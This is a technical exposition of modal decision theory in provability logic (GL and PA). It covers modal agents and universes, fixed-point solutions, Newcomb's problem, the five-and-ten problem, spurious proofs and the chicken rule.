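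- A decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe. It is a provably exclusive and exhaustive list T₁(u), ..., Tₘ(u), where u stands for u₁, ..., uₙ. These variables may occur only inside boxes.

The chocolate agent doesn't fit the last definition, because □(A → o) contains variables for both the agent's own action and the outcome. In a comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Fallenstein first proposed a version that allowed both kinds of variable. The two versions are equally general, because the fixed point theorem lets us remove the action variables.

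Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a procedure for finding the fixed point. In a ↔ □(a → u), we first replace the whole boxed formula with ⊤, which gives a ↔ ⊤, so the solution is ⊤. We then substitute ⊤ for a inside the original box, which gives □(⊤ → u), or simply □u. So an agent that says yes when PA proves that "yes" leads to chocolate is equivalent to one that says yes when PA proves that it will get chocolate. This is because if PA proves a → u, the agent says yes, and PA can prove that it does, so it also proves u. As a decision theory with two actions, the agent is therefore T₁(u) = □u₁ and T₂(u) = ¬□u₁, where u₁ is the outcome with chocolate.

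Barasz and colleagues prove a similar result for games, showing that a player that also searches for proofs about its own move can do no more than a player that does not.

### Running and reasoning

Only universes may contain variables outside boxes. A variable outside a box stands for what actually happens, so a universe with an unboxed a₁ depends on the action itself, like a program that calls the agent and uses the result. A variable inside a box contributes only what PA proves about it. Since all of a decision theory's variables are boxed, it can use what PA proves about the universe but cannot run the universe.

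A universe may also contain boxed variables, which describe a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent. But if all its variables were boxed, the outcome could depend on an action only through what PA proves about the agent. If the agent took the first action but PA could not prove that it did, the outcome would be the same as if it had not. The universe therefore has to contain the agent's actual action, and the requirement that all variables be boxed applies to the agent instead.

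The value of Tᵢ at stage n depends only on the universe at earlier stages. The value of Pⱼ at stage n may also depend on the agent at stage n. We can therefore fill in a table stage by stage, computing the agent's entries before the universe's.

### Every pair has exactly one solution

Take a decision theory T with m actions and a decision problem P with the same m actions, and suppose both use the same n levels of outcome. A joint solution is an agent A and a universe U for which GL proves all of these equivalences:

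```
Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(U₁, ..., Uₙ)     for every action i
Uⱼ ↔ Pⱼ(A₁, ..., Aₘ)     for every level j
```

To find one, we replace each uⱼ in Tᵢ with Pⱼ(a). Every uⱼ in Tᵢ is inside a box, so every Pⱼ(a) that replaces it is too, and the resulting formula Tᵢ(P(a)) is fully modalized even if a occurs outside boxes in P. By the fixed point theorem, there are closed formulas A₁, ..., Aₘ for which GL proves Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)). Setting Uⱼ = Pⱼ(A) satisfies both lines.

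These lists are also a proper agent and a proper universe. GL proves that exactly one of T₁(u), ..., Tₘ(u) is true whatever u is, so it also proves that exactly one of A₁, ..., Aₘ is true. The argument for U is the same.

Suppose that B and V are another joint solution. Each Vⱼ is provably equivalent to Pⱼ(B), so GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)). A and B are then fixed points of the same fully modalized formulas, and the uniqueness of fixed points gives Aᵢ ↔ Bᵢ for every i. Substituting equivalents in P gives Pⱼ(A) ↔ Pⱼ(B), and hence Uⱼ ↔ Vⱼ. The joint solution is therefore unique up to provable equivalence.

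This proof fails if the agent and the universe can each run the other. Suppose the agent acts exactly when the good outcome occurs, so that a ↔ u with no box. If the universe gives the good outcome exactly when the agent doesn't act, then u ↔ ¬a, and the two definitions require a ↔ ¬a, which is impossible. If it gives the good outcome exactly when the agent does act, then u ↔ a, and any formula can serve as both a and u. In both cases, the corresponding programs would call each other forever.

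Barasz and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier approach to games between programs, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. That approach looks for combinations of strategies that are consistent with each other when each depends on the other's output. There are often several such combinations or none, so the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing a move.

Boxing the agent's variables is sufficient for a unique solution but not always necessary. For example, an agent could safely run a universe that ignores the agent. Finding a necessary condition for fixed points to exist is an open problem, according to Arbital.

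The agent doesn't receive the slot in a decision problem, so the slot isn't the explicit parameter that Nesov warned about, though it may look like it. The agent's formulas refer only to the outcomes U₁, ..., Uₙ, which have no variables left once the slot has been filled. Replacing the universe's list of formulas with a provably equivalent list doesn't change the agent's action, because provably equivalent formulas can replace each other inside boxes. The agent therefore doesn't have to identify itself within the universe, which another comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* counts as one of the model's main attractions.

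Applying the model to an ordinary program still requires finding the formulas P, which means proving in PA that each statement about the program's payoff is equivalent to the corresponding formula about the agent's action. That proof may be hard to find for a scrambled program, and the model provides no method for doing so.

### Newcomb's problem line by line

In the Newcomb program from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, let a₁ stand for "A() = 1" (taking only the second box), a₂ for "A() = 2" (taking both), and b for "the second box is full". The program then translates as follows:

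| Line of the program | Translation |
|---|---|
| `first = 1,000` | no formula, because the amount never varies |
| `second = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0` | b ↔ a₁ |
| `if A() = 1: return second` | a₁ ∧ b means 1,000,000; a₁ ∧ ¬b means 0 |
| `otherwise: return first + second` | ¬a₁ ∧ b means 1,001,000; ¬a₁ ∧ ¬b means 1,000 |

We now replace b with a₁ and sort the payoffs from best to worst:

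```
P₁(a) = ¬a₁ ∧ a₁        1,001,000     equivalent to ⊥
P₂(a) = a₁ ∧ a₁         1,000,000     equivalent to a₁
P₃(a) = ¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₁       1,000         equivalent to ¬a₁
P₄(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬a₁        0             equivalent to ⊥
```

Exactly one of the four formulas is true whether a₁ is true or false, as the definition requires. "Otherwise" has to be written as ¬a₁ rather than a₂. If the third formula used a₂, the list would not be provably exhaustive, because a₁ and a₂ are unrelated variables in GL and could both be false.

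We can pair this problem with the chocolate agent's decision theory by choosing a target. Suppose the agent takes only the second box if PA proves that it gets at least 1,000,000, and otherwise takes both:

```
T₁(u) = □(u₁ ∨ u₂)
T₂(u) = ¬□(u₁ ∨ u₂)
```

Substituting the problem into the theory gives A₁ ↔ □(⊥ ∨ A₁), which simplifies to A₁ ↔ □A₁. This is Henkin's sentence, and its solution is ⊤. The agent takes only the second box, U₂ is ⊤, and the payoff is 1,000,000.

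If the same agent aims for 1,001,000 instead, T₁(u) becomes □u₁. Substitution gives A₁ ↔ □⊥. Since □⊥ is false, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. A single fixed target therefore works badly if the agent cannot reach it. Modal UDT avoids this by trying the outcomes in order, from best to worst.

Slepnev writes the problem with a separate formula for the prediction. A is true if the agent takes only the second box, P is true if the predictor expects it to, and B₁ and B₂ are true if the agent gets the money from the first and second box:

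```
P  ↔ A
B₁ ↔ ¬A
B₂ ↔ P
```

He adds a definition of A that goes through the possible combinations of boxes in order of preference. In the solution, A and B₂ are true and B₁ is false, so the agent takes one box and gets the million. The first line also covers a predictor like Nesov's agent2(), which PA proves to agree with the agent. A predictor that searches for proofs about the agent would need a different first line, P ↔ □A.

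### What the format cannot express

Modal formulas have no explicit quantifiers, so a modal universe cannot generalise over agents or numbers. For example, it cannot contain the rule "pay the agent if it does at least as well as every other agent would". The only quantifier is implicit in □, which means that a proof exists.

Solovay's theorem concerns what PA proves about sentences that modal formulas can express. It does not provide a modal formula for every arithmetical universe. Slepnev cites the theorem when he describes the GL version as equivalent to one that uses arbitrary sentences of arithmetic, but he also lists the GL version as decidable.

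Probabilities are also missing, although listing cases can sometimes replace them. Slepnev does this for the absent-minded driver, a problem adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). A driver passes two identical intersections and gets home only by continuing at the first and exiting at the second. The driver can't remember which intersection is which, but sees a coin flip at each one. Let A₁ mean "continue on heads" and A₂ mean "continue on tails". The formula U₁₂ says that the driver gets home if the first coin lands heads and the second tails, and the other three formulas cover the remaining cases:

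```
U₁₁ ↔ ⊥
U₁₂ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬A₂
U₂₁ ↔ ¬A₁ ∧ A₂
U₂₂ ↔ ⊥
```

The agent ranks outcomes by how many of these formulas are true. Continuing on exactly one side of the coin makes one of them true, so the driver gets home with probability 1/4. Always continuing or always exiting makes none of them true. The method works because the four cases are equally likely, but it becomes unwieldy with more coins, since ten flips produce 1,024 cases.

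A comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* suggests letting each outcome stand for an expected value instead. The agent would then have to prove that exact value, which is often impractical in complicated situations. Neither method represents uncertainty about mathematics. If PA doesn't settle a question, the agent can't treat one answer as more likely than the other. Barasz and colleagues leave open what would happen if probabilistic reasoning replaced provability, but point out that this would allow mixed strategies and introduce the difficulties of bargaining.

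An ordinary program can return any natural number, but a modal universe would need a separate formula for each number. GL couldn't state that exactly one of these formulas is true, because its own formulas must be finite. Grouping payoffs into finitely many ranges avoids this problem, but the agent then can't distinguish payoffs within a range. The commenter who praises the model for not requiring the agent to identify itself also considers an agent that spreads its belief over all programs. This agent faces infinitely many possible outcomes, so they conclude that the modal method no longer applies and that the agent would have to search for proofs within a time limit.

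Because □ means provable by a proof of any length, a decision problem can't penalise an agent for thinking too long, or include a predictor that stops searching after a million steps. We can make a predictor weaker or stronger only by changing the theory in which it searches for proofs, for example from PA to PA+1.

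## What it means for a universe to depend on an agent, and how this is decided

Changing the agent in a decision problem may not change the outcome. Examples with two actions and two outcomes are enough to show when it does. In these examples, a single variable a can represent the agent, and it is true if the agent takes the first action and false if it takes the second. A single formula P(a) is true if the good outcome occurs and false if the bad one does.

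The quickest test is to look for a in P(a). If a doesn't occur there, the outcome can't depend on the agent. But if a does occur, nothing follows. The formula a ∨ ¬a contains a twice and is true whatever the agent does, much like the program that returns A() − A(). A truth table exposes that case, but boxes can hide others:

```
□(□a → a) → □a
```

As a universe, this formula involves two proof searches about the agent, and the outcome is good unless the first succeeds and the second fails. That never happens, because the formula is an instance of Löb's axiom. The test also treats equivalent universes differently. For example, ⊤ and a ∨ ¬a always give the same outcome, but only the second contains a.

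### Independence and provable extensionality

A better definition compares agents. P(a) is independent of the agent when GL proves

```
P(a) ↔ P(b)
```

where b is a new variable for a second agent. Nothing links a to b, so the theorem covers agents that act differently as well as agents that act alike. If GL proves it, GL also proves P(a) ↔ P(⊤), with ⊤ in place of b, and P(⊤) has no variables. We can therefore always rewrite an independent universe so that the agent disappears from it.

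Provable extensionality is a weaker condition. It only requires agents that take the same action to get the same outcome:

```
(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))
```

Fallenstein introduced this condition to capture what makes a problem fair, which is that it rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it reached its decision. Every independent universe is provably extensional, because GL proves the right-hand side without assuming the left-hand side. The universe P(a) = a is provably extensional but not independent. The universe P(a) = □a is neither. The agents ⊤ and ¬□⊥ both take the first action, but PA proves this only for ⊤, so only ⊤ gets the good outcome in this universe.

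Whether each definition is met depends on whether GL proves a particular formula. GL is decidable, so an algorithm can check both definitions for every modal decision problem. For □a, it would find a counterexample with two worlds, w and v, where v is accessible from w. Both a and b are true at w, but only a is true at v. Then a ↔ b holds at w, even though □a is true there and □b is false.

A universe that only runs the agent, with every a outside the boxes, needs no such search. If a and b have the same truth value, exchanging them cannot change the value of the formula, so extensionality is a propositional tautology. The following converse does not come from the literature, but it takes only three lines. Suppose P(a) is provably extensional, and put first ⊤ and then ⊥ in place of b:

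```
a  → (P(a) ↔ P(⊤))
¬a → (P(a) ↔ P(⊥))
P(a) ↔ (a ∧ P(⊤)) ∨ (¬a ∧ P(⊥))
```

On the right of the last line, a occurs only outside boxes, because P(⊤) and P(⊥) are closed. A universe is therefore provably extensional exactly when we can rewrite it so that it runs the agent but never refers to what can be proved about the agent. Any remaining boxes concern only arithmetic.

| Good outcome P(a) | Does a occur? | Independent? | Provably extensional? |
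|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | no | yes | yes |
| a ∨ ¬a | yes | yes | yes |
| □(□a → a) → □a | yes | yes | yes |
| a | yes | no | yes |
| a ∧ □⊥ | yes | no | yes |
| □a | yes | no | no |
| □a ∨ □¬a | yes | no | no |

The formula a ∧ □⊥ describes a universe U_M whose machine M searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the formula is false whatever the agent does, so the agent's action makes no actual difference. GL can't prove this, because it would have to prove ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. Failing the test for independence therefore means that PA can't prove that the action makes no difference. In a provably extensional universe, we can check whether it actually makes one by comparing the final values of P(⊤) and P(⊥). Here these formulas are □⊥ and ⊥, and both are false.

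Comparing two constant agents was enough to define dependence for U_M, which only runs its agent, but it misses the kind of dependence in the last row of the table. The universe there, □a ∨ □¬a, gives the good outcome to any agent whose action PA can prove. An agent that always takes the first action gets it, and so does one that always takes the second. The agent ¬□⊥ doesn't, because PA can't prove which action it takes.

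When each action has its own variable, both definitions need an extra premise for each agent, stating that exactly one of its variables is true and that PA proves this. Without these premises, GL doesn't prove (a₁ ∨ a₂) ↔ (b₁ ∨ b₂), even though both sides are true for any agents with two actions, because nothing in GL relates the four variables. Provability in PA matters when the universe contains the variables inside boxes.

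The variables also stand for more than modal agents. By Solovay's theorem, a theorem of GL holds for every sentence of arithmetic that we put in place of a variable, including sentences that no modal formula expresses. An invented universe shows that the difference can matter:

```
□(□a → ¬a) ∨ □(□¬a → a)
```

Let a closed formula A fill the slot. If A is false at stage 0, □A is false at every later stage, so □A → ¬A is true at every stage. If A is true at stage 0, the same reasoning applies to □¬A → A. Every modal agent therefore gets the good outcome, and PA proves this. But GL doesn't prove the formula when the variable a is left in it. The formula is false at a world with exactly two accessible worlds, neither accessible from the other, if a is true at one of them and false at the other. So there is a sentence of arithmetic for which PA cannot prove that the good outcome occurs.

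Arbital's page on *provability logic* mentions a stronger version of Solovay's result, the uniform completeness theorem. It gives a single assignment of arithmetical sentences to variables such that whenever GL fails to prove a formula, PA fails to prove its translation under this assignment. One fixed pair of sentences can therefore serve as test agents for every two-action universe. P(a) is independent exactly when PA proves that these two agents get the same outcome.

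### What remains once the slot is filled

Independence and extensionality are properties of a universe with an empty slot for an agent. Once an agent A fills the slot, the universe becomes a closed formula, P(A), with no variables. Two different decision problems can then be indistinguishable.

The chocolate agent, which says yes exactly when PA proves that "yes" leads to chocolate, gives an example. Imagine a fifth host who ignores the answer and hands out chocolate if PA is consistent. The agent's definition is A ↔ □(A → o), with o = ¬□⊥:

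| Formula | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(A → o) | true | false | false |
| A | true | false | false |
| o | false | true | true |
| A → o | false | true | true |

The solution is □⊥ for the agent and ¬□⊥ for the outcome. The host who gives chocolate only to those who say no leads to the same two formulas. Only this host's decision depends on the agent's answer, but a procedure that receives just the solved formulas can't distinguish the two hosts.

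The same thing happens with any agent A and any outcome formula U. The universe that returns U whatever its agent does becomes U when we substitute A for a. So does the universe U ↔ (a ↔ A), which gives the opposite outcome to any agent that acts differently from A.

*Third-person counterfactuals* discusses an example due to Nate Soares in which an agent with three actions always takes the third, so its formulas are ⊥, ⊥ and ⊤. One outcome has the formula ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). Any of these constants could have come from the agent, and the formula doesn't show which ones did. The post concludes that, given only this formula, there is no good answer to what would have happened under another action.

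GL may still prove the implication Aᵢ → Uⱼ, which means that if the agent takes action i, outcome j occurs. For closed formulas, this implication is a theorem exactly when outcome j occurs at every stage at which the agent takes action i. The stages serve as alternatives to what the agent actually does, since the actual world contains none.

*Third-person counterfactuals* uses this to judge someone else's agent by what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. Action i leads to outcome j if GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. The definition gives no answer in two cases. If GL proves ¬Aᵢ, the agent does not take the action at any stage, so there are not enough counterfactuals. If GL proves no implication from Aᵢ to a single outcome, the action occurs with different outcomes at different stages, so the counterfactuals are ambiguous.

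Applied to the five hosts, the definition gives these results:

| Who gets chocolate | Solution for A | "Yes" leads to | "No" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | ⊤ | chocolate | no answer |
| nobody | □⊥ | no chocolate | no chocolate |
| those who say yes | ⊤ | chocolate | no answer |
| those who say no | □⊥ | no chocolate | chocolate |
| everyone, if PA is consistent | □⊥ | no chocolate | chocolate |

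The second and fourth rows correctly describe what those hosts would do. The last row is wrong, since that host would treat both answers alike. The agent says yes only at stage 0, where PA is inconsistent, and that inconsistency also makes the host withhold the chocolate. The answer and the outcome vary together, although neither affects the other. The error is harmless here because the agent gets its chocolate either way.

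### Why the agent doesn't have to find itself

An outside observer may need the agent's place in the universe to be marked, but the agent does not. Abram Demski praised this feature in a comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, explaining that the agent only needs to know what follows logically from supposing that it takes each action. It therefore treats any program that is provably equivalent to its own as a copy of itself.

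Decision theories based on graphs lack this advantage. Causal decision theory, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, represents the environment as a network of causes in which one node is the agent's action. To evaluate an action, it cuts the links into that node, sets the node's value, and follows the effects through the rest of the network. Someone must first decide which part of the world that node represents, which is difficult if, for example, the agent runs on several machines at once.

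An updateless version would use a node for the agent's algorithm, so that changing the node also changes every copy of the algorithm. But then whoever draws the graph must recognise the algorithm wherever it runs, even in another programming language or deliberately obscured code. The theory also needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the outputs of others, and Soares and Fallenstein say it is not at all clear how to define such a rule.

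Proof search avoids both tasks because the environment is an algorithm that contains the agent. A proof that a particular action leads to a particular outcome already covers every way the outcome depends on the agent, however the agent is embedded.

The other program need not be an exact copy of the agent. Let C be the formula for its action. If PA proves C ↔ A, we can replace C with A throughout the universe. If PA proves C ↔ ¬A, we can replace C with ¬A, so a program that always does the opposite of the agent is no harder to handle. As before, the equivalence must be provable, not just true.

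Soares and Fallenstein use a less regular opponent to show how difficult the graphs are to draw. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They don't work this case out with proofs, but the method of listing equally likely cases, which Slepnev used for the absent-minded driver, can handle it. We need five cases. The opponent's formula is A in four of them and ¬A in the fifth, where A means that the agent cooperates. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0:

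```
agent cooperates:  4 × 2 + 0 = 8     average 1.6
agent defects:     4 × 1 + 3 = 7     average 1.4
```

PA proves both totals from the definitions. The agent can therefore prove that cooperating has the higher average, without anyone having to decide whether the opponent counts as a copy.

### Actions that the agent provably does not take

Relying on implication has a drawback. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take an action, it also proves that taking the action would lead to every outcome. The proof may not use any facts about how the universe works.

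Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with three actions, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the agent always plays Low, and an observer wants to know what it should have played. The observer starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it, trying Med before High. PA proves that the agent doesn't play Med, so it also proves "if the agent plays Med, the outcome is 3". The observer therefore wrongly concludes that Med, rather than High, was the best choice.

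The definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* avoids this wrong answer because it gives no answer here. It requires that PA not prove that the agent avoids the action, and Med and High both fail this requirement. An agent that searches for proofs about its own choice has an additional safeguard, built into modal UDT, that an observer studying someone else's agent lacks.

People seem able to reason from an impossible premise without concluding that every statement follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if this claim were true, and our reasoning would still seem sound after someone proved the claim false. In formal logic, however, a refuted premise implies every statement, including both that encryption would fail and that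 it wouldn't.

Stronger theories help with ambiguity, but not with this problem. For example, suppose an agent always says yes to the host who gives chocolate if PA is consistent. The agent gets no chocolate at stage 0 but gets some from stage 1 on, so PA cannot prove either outcome. PA+1 rules out stage 0 and proves that "yes" leads to chocolate. In the comments under *Third-person counterfactuals*, the participants consider a definition that allows such added axioms. Action i would lead to outcome j if there were a true closed formula φ for which GL proves φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ) but not φ → ¬Aᵢ. One participant adds that it is enough to consider formulas of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, the axioms that the theories PA+n add to PA.

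The comments don't spell out what this version amounts to, but we can work it out from the stages. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ removes the first n stages. For an action that the agent doesn't actually take, we can remove every stage before the last one at which it takes the action. The action then leads to whatever outcome occurs at that stage. The action that the agent does take leads to the actual outcome. No ambiguous cases remain, but an action that the agent takes at no stage still implies everything. The revised definition also repeats the earlier mistake about the chocolate agent and the host who ignores it, because that agent says yes only at stage 0.

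### Computing the answer

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates what two modal agents do when they play each other, and Barasz and colleagues used it to check the examples in their paper. Such programs fill in tables of stages like the one for the fifth host. LessWrong's page on *modal combat* (games between these agents) describes the evaluation as quick, which fits the polynomial bound for closed formulas.

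Fallenstein and Soares added a Haskell implementation of modal UDT to the program. The user supplies a universe with a slot, a default action, and a number that selects PA or one of the theories PA+n. The code builds a boxed implication for each pair of outcome and action, then computes what the agent does. Fallenstein warned that they had written it quickly and could not guarantee that it was correct. It was still useful right away, because its answer for a predictor that searches for proofs led them to a mistake in a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard.

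An evaluator of this kind takes an agent and a universe and returns an action and an outcome. The completed table also shows which implications from actions to outcomes are provable, since the provable ones are those true at every stage. Deciding whether a universe with an empty slot is independent or provably extensional requires a full prover for GL, because those questions contain free variables.

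No evaluator finds the formula that describes a given program. In a comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Fallenstein wished for an "interpreter" that would accept UDT written as a program with a halting oracle and use modal logic to work out what it does. The Haskell extension does part of this. It provides a small language with loops over finite lists, provability tests, and commands that return an action, and converts programs written in it into formulas. It doesn't translate universes written in an ordinary programming language.

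No algorithm can find a correct formula for every program that has one. Suppose the universe U_M runs a machine M before it reads the agent's action. Then a is a correct description of U_M if M halts, and ⊥ is correct if it doesn't. An algorithm that always found a correct description would solve the halting problem, because we could substitute ⊤ for a in the description and evaluate the result, which would be true exactly when M halts.

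A search through PA's proofs can still succeed in particular cases. If M is the machine that looks for a contradiction in PA, the search will eventually find a proof that "U_M pays 1,000,000" is equivalent to a ∧ □⊥.

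## Modal UDT: choosing by proof

Modal UDT works through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. It therefore needs no fixed target like the one that misled the earlier Newcomb agent. With m actions and n levels of outcome, the procedure is:

```
for each outcome j = 1, ..., n, from best to worst:
    for each action i = 1, ..., m, in order:
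        if PA proves "if I take action i, outcome j occurs":
            take action i and stop
if every search has failed:  take action 1
```

The order of the actions is arbitrary, and any action can serve as the default in the last line.

Each of the mn checks in this procedure is a boxed formula □(aᵢ → uⱼ). The agent takes action i if some check for action i succeeds and every earlier check fails. With two actions and two outcomes, this gives:

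```
a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → u₁) ∨ (¬□(a₂ → u₁) ∧ (□(a₁ → u₂) ∨ ¬□(a₂ → u₂)))
a₂ ↔ ¬□(a₁ → u₁) ∧ (□(a₂ → u₁) ∨ (¬□(a₁ → u₂) ∧ □(a₂ → u₂)))
```

The general formula has one case for each outcome j, joined by "or":

```
aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(aᵢ → uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(aₖ → uₗ) ]
```

Here ⋀ joins the negations of all checks before the one for action i and outcome j. The formula for action 1 has one more case, in which all mn checks fail.

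These formulas meet the definition of a decision theory. The agent takes only the action of the first check that succeeds, or only action 1 if none does. GL proves this by cases, so the formulas are provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive. They mention the agent's own actions only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem removes those mentions. The variables for the universe stay inside boxes throughout.

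*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a cruder recipe for any program that queries a provability oracle with a fixed, finite list of questions. For mn questions, there are 2ᵐⁿ possible sets of answers. We run the program on each set, note which action it returns, and use "or" to join the sets that lead to action i.

At stage 0 every check succeeds, so modal UDT takes action 1. At later stages a box can only change from true to false, so the first successful check either stays the same or moves further down the list. If the universe contains no boxes of its own, the agent settles on an action by stage mn.

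### Newcomb's problem in stages

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, let a₁ mean that the agent takes one box. Suppose that the list contains only the outcomes 1,000,000, which occurs if a₁ is true, and 1,000, which occurs if it is false. If the agent considers one-boxing first, its first check is □(a₁ → a₁), which holds at every stage:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 and later |
|---|---|---|
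| Check: one box gives 1,000,000 | true | true |
| Action | one box | one box |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The full translation of the program also had two outcomes that never occur, 1,001,000 and 0. When we put 1,001,000 at the top of the list and 0 at the bottom, the agent first checks whether either action leads to 1,001,000. Because the formula for that outcome is ⊥, "one box gives 1,001,000" is equivalent to ¬a₁, and "two boxes give 1,001,000" is equivalent to a₁.

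| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check: □¬a₁ | true | false | false |
| Second check: □a₁ | true | true | false |
| Third check: □(a₁ → a₁) | true | true | true |
| Action | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The third check always succeeds, so the agent never gets as far as the outcome 0. It actually takes one box, but at stage 1 it takes two.

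At stage 1, a statement counts as provable in PA if it holds at stage 0. The agent takes one box at stage 0, so at stage 1 PA proves that it takes one box, and hence that taking both would yield 1,001,000. The agent acts on this proof, takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

If PA is sound, this never happens in reality, but the hypothetical mistake affects what PA can prove. Since the agent takes two boxes at stage 1, neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that it takes one. PA+2 can, because the agent takes one box at every stage from 2 on. If the agent considers two-boxing first, it takes two boxes only at stage 0, so PA+1 can already prove that it takes one.

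### The five-and-ten problem

If an agent searches in a different order, a provable fact about itself can lead it to make a bad decision. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent gets 5 if it takes the first action and 10 if it takes the second. The universe contains no predictor and refers to the agent only through this action.

Consider a naive agent that looks for one provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff. For taking 5, it tries the payoff 5 first and immediately finds a proof. For taking 10, it tries the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 in that order. The agent never gets 0, so PA proves "if I take 10, I get 0" only if it proves that the agent doesn't take 10. In that case, the agent records a payoff of 0 for taking 10, and takes 5. Otherwise it records the correct payoff of 10, and takes 10. If f means that the agent takes 5, its definition reduces to

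```
f ↔ □f
```

This is Henkin's sentence, whose solution is ⊤. The agent takes 5, and PA proves that it does.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to derive this result for an agent program. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, then it also proves "if I take 10, I get 0". The agent finds that proof before the correct one, so it takes 5. PA can verify this argument, so it proves that if "the agent takes 5" is provable, then the agent takes 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes 5.

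Every statement the agent relied on is true. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true because the agent doesn't take 10, and the agent doesn't take 10 because it found a proof of that statement. The argument requires the order of the search to be provable in PA. Otherwise, PA could not prove that if a misleading proof exists, the agent would find it first.

Slepnev constructed another such agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* in 2012. This agent receives a proof from a separate program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The universe again pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The separate program looks for a proof of this statement:

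```
X:  if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5,
    and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5
```

If X has a proof, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1. The first half of X is then true because of how the universe works, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore takes action 1 and loses 5, even though the proof is valid.

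That proof searcher was malicious by design, but Slepnev points out that a harmless-looking one could do the same. Suppose the universe performs a long computation before it gives a payoff of 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best must cover this computation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

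### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to add a rule that the agent applies before comparing any payoffs. If it can prove that it won't take an action, it takes that action immediately. This became known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dates the rule's explicit form to April 2011 and gives his original wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

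A comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains that the main reason for bringing in a halting oracle was to remove the arbitrary limit on the search. But an unlimited search will come across spurious proofs if there are any, so Slepnev's agent with an oracle needed Nesov's rule. The agent works in three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
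2. For each action, find a payoff that provably follows from it. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the text of the universe alone that one-boxing gives 1,000,000 and two-boxing gives 1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing gives 42. The two payoffs for one-boxing contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so this can't happen, and PA doesn't prove 42 or any other wrong payoff. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

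This argument needs PA to be sound, not just consistent. If PA were consistent but unsound, it could prove that the agent avoids an action the agent takes. This need not lead to a contradiction, because the action depends on an oracle whose answers PA can't always verify, so PA might not prove that the agent takes it. PA also can't carry out the whole argument, because part of the conclusion is that certain proofs don't exist.

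Readers of the post suggested other ways to tell spurious implications from genuine ones. One was to reject "if P, then Q" whenever PA has a shorter proof of "not P" or of Q. Slepnev replied that someone could set a Löbian trap for this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action would be impossible. For that to work, all copies of the agent would have to make the same random choice at the same time, which Slepnev considered unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

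The chicken rule has drawbacks too. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, which doesn't work if the action has probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for probabilities over logical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

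The rule affects what agents do at stages 0 and 1. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, studied agents that follow it while choosing whether to cooperate or defect. He proved that two such agents both defect if PA is inconsistent (stage 0), and both cooperate if PA is consistent but PA+1 is not (stage 1). At stage 0, PA proves every statement, so each agent obeys the first chicken check in its code. At stage 1, PA proves that the agents defect, so they cooperate.

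### Why best-first search needs no separate rule

Modal UDT has no explicit rule for taking actions it provably avoids, but the second Newcomb table shows that it behaves this way anyway. With the impossible outcome 1,001,000 at the top of the list, the first two checks were □¬a₁ and □a₁. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take one box, the agent takes one box, and if PA proves that it doesn't take two, it takes two. An impossible outcome at the top of the list therefore has exactly the same effect as the chicken rule.

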